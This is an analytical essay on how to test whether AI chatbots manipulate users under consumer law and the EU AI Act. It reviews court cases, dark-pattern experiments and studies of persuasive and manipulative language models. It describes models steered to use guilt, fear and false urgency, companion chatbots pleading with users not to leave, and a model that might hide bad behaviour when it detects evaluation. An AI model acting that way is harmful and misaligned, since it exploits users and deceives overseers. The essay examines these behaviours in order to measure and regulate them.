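On these figures, the vitamin drink's 16% would probably be enough. But the cases should not be read as a rule that 15% is illegal and 7% is lawful, because percentages from surveys with a control group are not comparable with percentages from surveys without one. The stakes also vary, and it would be strange to require the same percentage for a claim that could kill people as for one that might cost them the price of a snack. *Firestone* concerned tyre safety, and the FTC demands "scrupulous accuracy" about safety.

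These thresholds also ignore audience size, which is a problem when applying them to AI. A chatbot that misleads 5% of its 100 million users about a medicine misleads five million people, but a court that looked only at the percentage might dismiss the case. The total would carry more weight under the FTC's unfairness policy, which adds up small harms.

Judges have also limited how much a survey can prove. Abbott Laboratories advertised its infant formula as the "1st Choice of Doctors", and consumers in a survey took this to mean that most doctors preferred it. More doctors preferred it than preferred any rival, but they were not always a majority. In *Mead Johnson v. Abbott* (2000), an appeals court refused to let the survey change the ordinary meaning of "first", which covers the leader with or without a majority. The judges worried that companies could otherwise use surveys to suppress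 true statements, since some people misunderstand almost anything.

A survey can also measure the wrong element of a legal claim. A jury found for Pizza Hut in a dispute over Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", but an appeals court reversed the result in 2000. The court accepted that advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough had made the slogan misleading. Pizza Hut, however, had not shown that the slogan affected what people bought. Many AI evaluations likewise show that users believed something false, but not that the belief changed a decision.

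### Europe's average consumer

The test in the European directive is how a practice affects the average consumer, or the average member of a group if the practice is aimed at one. The Court of Justice had already described the average consumer as reasonably observant in *Gut Springenheide* (1998). In that case, a German company sold its eggs as "six-grain", but the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The Court told national judges to consider what the average consumer would presumably expect.

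The Court still allowed judges who found the question particularly difficult to order a consumer poll or an expert report, and it left national law to determine what percentage of misled consumers justified a ban. German courts had often treated 10 to 15% as enough, which is close to the American figures. But the Court's description of the average consumer made such low percentages harder to defend, because a company could now reply that the misled minority had not been paying attention.

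The preamble to the 2005 directive states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". The European Commission repeats this in its guidance on the directive, and concludes that authorities can use their own judgement about what consumers would expect without having to order a survey.

A percentage therefore shows how real people responded, but the court has to decide how a partly idealised person would respond. Suppose a survey finds that 45% of users believed a chatbot that claimed to be a qualified nurse. One judge might reject the complaint because a reasonably observant person would have noticed the label identifying it as an AI. Another might find the claim misleading even if only 10% believed it, because the label appeared after users had described their symptoms. Both judges could better decide whether the users who believed the chatbot were being reasonable if the survey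 also recorded who saw the label, when they saw it and what they thought it meant.

In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court held that giving false information to a single consumer could be a misleading practice. A Hungarian cable company had given one customer the wrong end date for his subscription, and he ended up paying for two services at once. A chatbot that gives one user false information about a contract could likewise break consumer law, even if its error rate in an evaluation of 10,000 conversations is close to zero.

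European authorities do not have to prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour. *Canal Digital* (2016) concerned advertisements for Danish satellite television that displayed the monthly price more prominently than a separate six-monthly card fee. The Court asked whether the advertisements were likely to lead the average consumer to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. The directive covers practices that distort behaviour or are "likely to" do so. Point (a) of the AI Act applies the similar phrase "reasonably likely" to the harm, but the distortion must be the system's objective or its effect. A court may therefore want better evidence that behaviour changed under the AI Act, which could make point (a) harder to enforce than the directive.

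Under the Commission's guidance, even small choices can count as transactional decisions, including continuing to use a service or scrolling through a feed. On that reading, consumer law can protect a user's decision to spend another twenty minutes with a companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave, even if the user never spends any money.

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court addressed the objection that real people are less rational than the average consumer. The Italian competition authority had penalised a lender for offering customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance, because it thought that presenting them together could make people believe they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. The Court kept its definition of the average consumer but accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. It also held that selling the two products together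 is not automatically aggressive or unfair. An experiment that demonstrates a bias is therefore relevant to a case, but the authority still has to show that the practice, in its context, was likely to distort behaviour materially.

### Experiments on dark patterns

Unlike copy tests, which measure what people believe, studies of dark patterns (interface designs that trick or pressure users) more often measure what people do. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz report some of the best-known experiments. They asked more than 1,700 American adults about their attitudes to privacy, then told them that, based on their answers, they would be enrolled in a paid identity-theft protection plan unless they declined. Participants learned only at the end that the plan was fictitious.

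The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three designs. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version labelled the accept button as recommended and made people who wanted to refuse click through another screen and give a reason. The aggressive version added screens of information about identity theft, which people could not skip immediately, and a confusingly worded final question.

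| Design | Accepted the plan | Increase over control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | None |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 14.5 points |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 30.6 points |

These figures bear directly on the legal question of whether people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. If the mild design put off nobody who would have accepted under the control, then 14.5 of every 25.8 acceptances, or 56%, happened because of the design. On the same assumption, the share for the aggressive design is 73%. Both figures are above 50%, so either would help any customer who claimed in a civil case that the design had caused the purchase, because a claimant has to show that something is more likely than not.

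A defendant could use the same table to argue that neither design distorted the average consumer's behaviour, if "average" means the median person. Nearly three-quarters of the people who saw the mild design refused the plan, and so did most of those who saw the aggressive one. Both designs look unlawful under the FTC's "significant minority" approach, and the experiment can't establish which reading is correct.

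Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that the aggressive design made people noticeably angrier, while the mild one caused little backlash. A company or regulator that relied on complaints would therefore tend to overlook the mild design, even though it more than doubled sales. Raising the plan's price had little effect on how many people accepted it. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design, although other researchers have found no link between education and the ability to notice dark patterns.

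In a second experiment, the researchers tested individual techniques. Hiding information and asking trick questions each roughly doubled acceptance, while messages urging people to act quickly did not increase it. Counting the dark patterns on a website would treat all three techniques equally. It would measure propensity but not efficacy, which is how much a technique changes what people believe or do.

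The European Commission published a behavioural study in 2022. Researchers examined 75 popular websites and apps and found at least one dark pattern on 97% of them. They also ran an online experiment with 7,430 people in six EU countries. Participants stated their preferences and then chose between digital services, so the researchers could check whether each choice matched those preferences. This test is close to the idea of an informed decision, because the researchers judge each choice by the person's own aims and don't need to know which service is best.

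When the participants met dark patterns, average consumers made choices that conflicted with their preferences 47% of the time, and vulnerable consumers 51%. These figures include errors that people also make on honest websites, where they misread the options or change their minds. An evaluator has to subtract those errors before attributing the rest to the design. The small gap of four points between the groups suggests that dark patterns are a problem for ordinary consumers as well as vulnerable ones, which supports the Commission's work on a Digital Fairness Act that would apply to everyone.

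Both experiments tested study participants on services that the researchers had invented. People may click more carelessly in a survey than when spending their own money, or they may be more alert. Companies have much better data because they can run the same comparison on millions of real customers.

### Amazon's own measurements

The FTC used data of this kind in its case against Amazon over Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and video streaming. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. Before checkout, shoppers saw a page with a large orange button, labelled with an offer such as free two-day delivery, which signed them up for Prime. To refuse, they had to find a less conspicuous link, one version of which read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

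In early 2019, Amazon surveyed people who were cancelling Prime and recorded how many said they were cancelling because they had never intended to join. In September 2020, it estimated how many subscribers did not know they had a subscription. Both figures are blacked out in the public version of the complaint. A survey of people who cancel is also an imperfect measure of accidental enrolment, because it leaves out everyone who still hasn't noticed the charge and may include people who wanted Prime, changed their minds and found it easier to call the purchase a mistake.

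According to the FTC, Amazon's executives also knew that a clearer sign-up process would hurt the business. An internal memorandum rejected "clarifying" it because of the "shock" to business performance, and in December 2020 executives decided to reverse changes that would have helped prevent accidental sign-ups. A sharp fall in subscriptions after a page is made clearer is evidence that the unclear page was producing many of them, much as a control advertisement reveals the effect of a misleading claim. This evidence isn't conclusive, because extra text can also put off people who would have been happy with the service. But if a company expected a clearer explanation to reduce sign-ups, it is hard for it to argue that customers already understood the offer.

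Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", and customers had to confirm on three successive pages that they wanted to leave. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) quotes an internal document that described the project's goal as improving Amazon's ability "to retain members who attempt to cancel". In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed a button from "Cancel My Benefits" to "Continue to Cancel", so that customers would not think they had already cancelled. American customers did not get the new label until October 2022.

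The court's order of 17 September 2025 ruled on both sides' requests for a decision without a trial. The FTC had produced Amazon's cancellation surveys, which showed that many customers had signed up by accident, and a document that called such sign-ups "an unspoken cancer". Several Amazon employees testified that the number was small. Amazon also had a team working to reduce customers' frustrations, and the executives the FTC had sued denied that the designs were deceptive. Because the evidence conflicted, Judge John Chun left most of the dispute to a jury. He found competing evidence on how simple it was to cancel, Courthouse News reported.

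The judge did decide one claim against Amazon before the trial, and it needed no survey. A 2010 statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the material terms before they collect billing information. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* explains that images of Amazon's website settled the claim by showing that the company collected billing details first. The order of two steps on a website is easy to check, but years of internal research had not made the standards "simple" and "informed consent" clear enough for the judge to rule on them without a jury. He also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague to enforce, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), a law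 firm's account of the case.

The trial began on 22 September 2025. A former Amazon researcher testified that the company had made its marketing of Prime clearer in response to the FTC's scrutiny (Yuan, 2025, *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*). On the fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict, the two sides settled for $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Its spokesman said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*).

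The FTC estimated that 35 million consumers were affected, which works out at about $43 each. The estimate includes both people who were tricked into joining and people who joined willingly but had trouble leaving, although Willkie describes all 35 million as people whom Amazon had tricked into joining. An evaluator who used the figure as a count of accidental sign-ups would be combining two different harms.

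The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, clear disclosure of the price and renewal terms, and an easy way to cancel by the same method the customer used to sign up. It does not set a maximum rate of accidental sign-ups. The measurements helped the FTC show that there was a problem and that Amazon knew about it, but the remedy consists of design requirements that anyone can check by looking at the website. As is typical in consumer law, judges and regulators in both the American and European cases considered percentages alongside the wording of the claim, the company's intentions and the stakes, and they seldom decided a case on a percentage alone.

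### Cases against chatbot providers

Consumer cases about AI have so far relied more on measurements of accuracy than on measurements of manipulation. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss. The evidence was unusually simple because the company had chosen the metric and published the number, so the FTC only had to show that the number was wrong.

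The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold an AI chatbot as a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that the FTC finalised in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that the chatbot performs as well as a human lawyer without adequate evidence. Under American law, an advertiser who makes an objective claim implies that there is a reasonable basis for it, so the absence of a test can itself make the claim deceptive. Article 5 of the AI Act has no similar rule, and a provider does not breach point (a) merely by failing to measure whether its chatbot manipulates people.

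Cases about companion chatbots have depended more on individual conversations. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her teenage son died, and her claims included one under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices. Her complaint quoted his exchanges with the company's chatbots at length. Such transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote to one person, which may be what matters most in a case about that person, but not how often it writes such things or how other users would have behaved without them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no court appears to have ruled against a companion provider based on a controlled measurement of its effect on users.

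The companies probably have better evidence. A company that has tested two versions of a chatbot's farewell message on its users, for example, already has a treatment group, a control group and a record of how long each group stayed. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

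## How can material distortion of behaviour be tested?

A company can see from its logs that a chatbot's farewell message kept users online longer, but a ban based on that effect also requires that the message impaired users' decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission explains how it interprets these conditions in its 2025 guidelines, and an evaluator can turn most of them into questions for an experiment.

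### The Commission's reading of point (a)

The Commission interprets material distortion as a substantial effect on people's behaviour that undermines their autonomy, and excludes minor influence. It defines appreciable impairment as a "substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions". Both "appreciable" and "substantially" are vague, and the definition gives no percentage.

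Its description of an informed decision is more useful. To make one, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour. This is close to the wider reading of "informed" in the companion chatbot example, which includes understanding why the chatbot pleads with users to stay.

The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but its aims are open and it gives people relevant, accurate information to weigh for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert, and it leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. A researcher can test for this by telling half the participants about the influence and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

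The Commission considers it enough that a system is capable of distorting behaviour, provided there is a plausible causal link between the technique and the effect. The wording of point (a) seems stricter, since it suggests that a system not designed to distort behaviour must actually have done so. Authorities may rely on scientific methods as well as on information about the system's real-life effects on people. If the courts accept the Commission's view, a good experiment could be enough for this element even when nobody has found a real user whose decision changed.

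| Legal phrase | The Commission's reading | Question for an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Materially distorting behaviour | A substantial effect, beyond minor influence | How many more people change their decision than in a control group? |
| Appreciably impairing | A substantially reduced ability to decide | Do people understand their choice less well after the conversation than the control group does? |
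| Informed decision | Knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible influence | Can people describe the options and what the system was trying to achieve? |
| A decision not otherwise taken | For manipulation, often one that full awareness of the influence would have prevented | Do people decide differently if they know about the influence? |
| Effect | A plausible causal link to the technique | Does the difference appear when only the technique varies? |
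| Significant harm | Depends on severity, scale, vulnerability, duration and reversibility, among other things | What does the changed decision cost people, and for how long? |

### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to answer the first of these questions. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. They ran each experiment separately in the UK, the US and India.

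Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again. In the policy experiments, some British participants considered whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. In finance, participants divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleep aid that worked fast but left people groggy and a slower one with fewer side effects.

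The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn about the topic in one of three ways. The control group read one-sided arguments on flip cards. In the "non-explicit steering" group, participants talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning them over to a policy, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. In the "explicit steering" group, the model's instructions also told it to use particular manipulative cues. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

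Akbulut and colleagues recorded two kinds of belief change towards the side that the cards or the model favoured. A belief "flipped" if the person began on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. A belief "strengthened" if the person began neutral or already on the favoured side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants could then act on their views. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus, which was £3 in Britain. In finance they could ask to see an adviser and stake about £1 more on their chosen investments. In health they could ask for advice or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers explained this in a compulsory debriefing.

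To measure propensity, they counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, making users doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. An LLM judge labelled every response from the policy experiments.

The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57.3% of the time on harder cases. The experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance on a small sample of the hard cases, and did not agree with lay raters at all. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a longer list of 17 tactics in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, while a language model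 hardly agreed with either of them. A propensity score can therefore depend heavily on who or what labels the borderline replies.

### Propensity and efficacy

Under explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the explicitly steered model often did not change many more minds, as the figures below show, so efficacy did not simply follow propensity. The figures are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

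| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
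| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In nine of the twelve rows, the difference between the two kinds of steering was not statistically significant. The exceptions were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. The researchers counted cues only on policy. An evaluator who relied on those counts alone would have rated the explicitly steered model more than three times as manipulative, although both kinds of steering had about the same effect on people on that topic.

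Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt after a participant had started resisting.

Propensity and efficacy are evidence for different elements of point (a). A high rate of manipulative cues bears on whether the system uses a banned technique, and a large effect bears on whether it distorts behaviour. An authority needs evidence of both elements and of a link between them. The model instructed not to deceive changed many people's views, so a large effect in this experiment does not show that manipulative cues caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the results of ordinary persuasion.

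Relying on a low propensity score also means assuming that the model behaves the same way outside the test. A system could get a perfect score by recognising when it is being evaluated and suspending its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends, which the Commission lists as an example of a deceptive technique.

The chatbot had large effects on investment choices, smaller ones on policy views and little effect on health choices. These effects were measured against a control that used flip cards, and the health cards, written as reviews from a supposed focus group, changed beliefs more than the cards for the other topics. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because of built-in safeguards. For both reasons, the experiment doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

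Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. The researchers pooled all three groups for these comparisons, including people who only saw the cards. The gaps may therefore partly reflect how readily people in each country donate or sign petitions, regardless of what they read. None of the three countries is in the EU, so a European regulator would have to decide how far the results apply to the people the AI Act protects.

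### How large is an "appreciable" effect?

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio compares the two groups:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share in the chatbot group and p₀ the share in the control group. Suppose 20% of a control group choose a risky fund, and 30% do so after talking to a chatbot. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.43, an odds ratio of 1.71. If the fund were so unattractive that only 2% of the control group chose it, the same ratio would raise the share to 3.4%. In a group of 1,000 people, the chatbot would change the outcome for 100 people in the first case and 14 in the second.

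In the DeepMind study, the odds ratio under non-explicit steering was about 1.25 both for signing the petition and for donating, but the share who signed rose by 5.2 percentage points and the share who donated by only 2.5. A lawyer who wanted to call an effect "appreciable" would probably quote the odds ratio for a rare outcome and the percentage-point gap for a common one, so evaluators should publish both, along with the share of people in each group who took the action.

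The gap also gives a rough estimate of the share of changed decisions that the chatbot caused. In finance, 65% of people with opposing views flipped after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 35% after reading the cards. If everyone persuaded by the cards would also have been persuaded by the chatbot, the chatbot caused 30 of every 65 flips, or 46%. That is slightly less than half, so an individual investor could not use this figure alone to show that the chatbot more likely than not changed their decision. The phrase "would not otherwise have taken" does not specify what the person would otherwise have been reading, which could change the estimate. If the control group had been given no cards, fewer people in it might have flipped, and the share caused by the chatbot would have been higher.

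Using any of these numbers as the threshold raises a more basic problem, because "appreciably" in the AI Act describes how far a technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. The odds ratio and the percentage-point gap instead describe how many people changed their decision. An evaluator who counts only changed decisions cannot always tell whether a chatbot severely impaired the judgement of a few people or slightly influenced a great many.

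### Changing minds with evidence

Good evidence can change a person's decision without impairing it. If a chatbot tells someone about a fund's high fees and the person moves their savings elsewhere, the chatbot has changed their behaviour by making them better informed.

This is a serious problem for tests of manipulation because chatbots seem to persuade largely by supplying information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and measured how much people's views shifted compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are now old, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

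A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Some well-known psychological techniques, such as recasting the issue in moral terms, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the set-ups tested.

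Most of this would look like lawful persuasion if every claim were true and relevant, but the more persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were rated as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated statistically that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

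The false claims don't appear to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models may have become less accurate simply because they were producing so many claims. Even so, someone who changes their mind because of a false statistic has made a less informed decision than someone who changes it because of a true one. A test that records only the size of the change gives both the same score.

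An evaluator can fact-check the conversations and report separately how many people changed their decision after hearing an important false claim. This brings the test closer to the legal question but doesn't settle it. The Commission notes that accurate information can mislead when presented in a distorting way. It also considers that incidental errors by a generative AI system may not count as deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

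Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Part of the gap between the chatbot and the flip cards in the DeepMind experiments may therefore come from the conversation itself. People can ask a chatbot about their own concerns, and answering them is not manipulative.

### Measures that come closer to impairment

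The most direct way to test whether people made an informed decision is to ask them about the facts relevant to it. Suppose chatbots A and B each raise the share of users who choose a risky fund from 20% to 30%. Researchers then ask everyone how much the fund could lose in a bad year. In the control group, 60% answer correctly, compared with 80% of A's users and 35% of B's. Chatbot A probably changed decisions by teaching people something, while B left its users knowing less than if they had never used it. The quiz in the DeepMind finance experiment tested whether participants understood the rules for their bonus, not the funds.

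Comprehension questions would miss influence that doesn't depend on ignorance, such as a guilt trip. Researchers can test for this influence by keeping the relevant facts the same and changing only the emotional pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then chose a farewell message to send. The companion either replied without manipulation or used one of five tactics, such as emotional pressure to respond or fear of missing out. Participants could press a prominent button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. If people who receive a manipulative reply stay longer, it's hard to argue that new evidence persuaded them. Some may stay out of curiosity, so the researchers also asked participants whether the reply had made them feel guilty.

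*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that used a similar method for advice. Each of the 120 participants completed twelve tasks with an AI model. Some responses appealed to authority, emotional urgency, popular opinion or moral duty, and others gave comparable advice in neutral language. The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a "behavioural vulnerability index" from 0 to 1. Appeals to authority scored highest, at 0.58, compared with 0.22 for neutral advice. The researchers followed up with participants after a day and a week, and reported that the effects of appeals to authority faded most slowly.

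Holding the content steady is a strength, but the index is a poor measure of material distortion. A score of 0.58 could mean that many people followed bad advice, or that they became upset and then ignored it. Of its three components, only compliance comes close to the legal idea of a changed decision, and the combined score can't show how many more people complied. Neutral advice also scored 0.32 on a separate index of how much influence persisted after a week, although it contained no manipulation.

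Asif and colleagues recruited a small sample, with an average age of 29, through academic mailing lists and professional online groups. Some of their statistics also conflict. They give the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and their index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. Their main test implies an effect size (partial eta squared) of about 0.19, less than half the 0.41 they report. The design is worth repeating with more people and simpler measures, but the study would be weak evidence in a case against a company.

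Another approach follows the Commission's idea that manipulation often leads people to make decisions they might not have made had they known about the influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy and had instructions to hide its persuasive goal. One group saw no notice, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions.

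| Notice | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

Labelling the chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew. Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot since 2 August 2026. This evidence suggests a provider could comply fully and still have much the same influence. Disclosing the purpose cut the effect roughly in half, but that alone does not show that disclosure removed the manipulation and left only persuasion.

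That would be too simple, because the chatbot's instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence. Someone who learns that a campaign is behind the chatbot may discount its true claims along with its false ones, and end up less well informed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't show which of the three mattered. An evaluator could check for excessive suspicion by attaching the same notice to a chatbot that gives balanced advice. If the notice reduced that chatbot's influence just as much, the experiment would be measuring distrust of chatbots that carry warnings.

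Smith and colleagues tested whether disclosure protects people from a chatbot with a harmful aim, such as steering users who ask for money advice towards risky choices. They recruited 488 Americans, and about half used an interface called DISARM, which labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives from its third reply onwards. Participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting without the labels, and 3.3 points with them. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so an evaluator should not take a user's confidence as a sign that the decision was well informed.

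After the conversation, Smith and colleagues told all participants about the chatbot's hidden incentive and asked them to rate its advice again, including whether they still planned to act on it. Ratings fell in both groups. This tests reversal, meaning whether people take back a decision once they know how someone influenced it. An advantage is that it compares each person's answers before and after the disclosure, but participants may also lower their ratings because they feel foolish or think the researchers expect it. Participants did not re-rate the belief changed by the chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the 15.3-point change would have remained after the disclosure.

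Measuring regret takes longer but requires no disclosure. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users and 20% of a control group choose a risky fund. Three months later, 40% of the investors in the chatbot group and 25% of those in the control group regret it. For every 100 users, the chatbot has produced ten more investors and seven more people who regret investing. Both groups hold the same fund, so a fall in the market can't easily explain the difference. However, people who never discover that the chatbot misled them may have no regrets, so a very effective manipulator could do well on this test.

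### Significant harm and the limits of experiments

Significant harm is the element an experiment can test least directly. Akbulut and colleagues decided not to test for it, mainly because researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm to find out whether a chatbot would. They also wanted to detect harms below the legal threshold, arguing that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society.

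That last argument works better as a reason for research than as an interpretation of point (a). The Commission considers the number of people affected when judging whether harm is significant, but it also expects the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case. A chatbot that costs a million people £1 each might therefore fall outside the ban, although American regulators could add those losses together under their unfairness policy.

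The Commission's other factors include how severe and long-lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. The stress of quitting smoking with a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques normally does too, because the health benefits outweigh the stress. A system can therefore score high on both propensity and efficacy and still be lawful under point (a).

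Researchers have found several ways to study manipulation without doing serious damage. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the model for the DISARM experiment, participants talked to an AI assistant about a fictional everyday situation and learned about its hidden incentive afterwards. They could stop at any time. The DeepMind team used real but small bonuses. Both methods protect participants, but they also make the experiment less like the harm it is meant to study. Someone who stakes £1 on a risky fund because a chatbot recommended it might be much more careful with their pension, or might trust the chatbot more after it had helped them for a year.

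Testing with simulated users avoids the ethical problem because no real person can be hurt. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations between Gemini and a language model playing the part of a participant. Under explicit steering, 64.5% of Gemini's responses to simulated users contained manipulative cues, compared with 30.3% of its responses to real people. Under non-explicit steering, the shares were 22.3% and 8.8%. An evaluator who relied on simulated users would have reported more than twice the propensity found with real people, and would have had no reliable evidence about harms such as lost money or sleep.

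Researchers can study some features of harm, such as how long it lasts, through harmless beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect on their political opinions remained. This result makes it harder for a provider to argue that a chatbot's influence ends with the conversation, although a changed political opinion is not itself an injury.

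An evaluator can estimate financial harm by combining an experiment with records of past losses. Suppose an investment assistant has 200,000 users, and an experiment shows that it raises the share who put most of their savings into a risky fund from 20% to 30%, or 20,000 additional people. If past records show that 5% of such investors lose money they need for rent or food, the assistant can be expected to cause serious losses for about 1,000 people. No participant has to lose their savings to produce this estimate. But it assumes that people behave with their savings as they did in the experiment. It also assumes that those whom the assistant persuaded can bear losses as well as those who chose the fund unprompted, which may well be too optimistic.

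Psychological harm is harder to estimate in this way. The legal paper *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that significant harm will be hard to prove for chatbots, where it may accumulate over time. The Commission also accepts that psychological harm can build up unnoticed and is harder to measure. It excludes harm from outside causes that the provider could neither foresee nor control, so a regulator would have to separate a companion chatbot's effects from those of, for example, a divorce that led the user to download it.

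A company could do this by removing the suspected technique. It could replace the pleading farewell with a plain goodbye for a random half of its users, then compare the two groups' sleep and mood after three months. Because the split is random, other causes of distress, such as divorces and lost jobs, would be about equally common in both groups. No user would face more pressure than before, but the company would still be exposing the other half to a message it suspects is harmful, and it would need to stop the trial as soon as the results showed harm.

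## How can exploitation of a vulnerability be tested?

A companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave may have little effect on most adults but a large one on a 13-year-old. Testing for a breach of point (b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, therefore requires evidence about the user as well as the chatbot.

### Which vulnerabilities count

The European Commission's guidelines describe vulnerability broadly, including cognitive, emotional and physical weaknesses, but the weakness must come from one of the three sources in the statute. Age covers everyone under 18 and older people. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A specific social or economic situation means belonging to a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or refugees. The situation can be temporary, as with unemployment or heavy debt.

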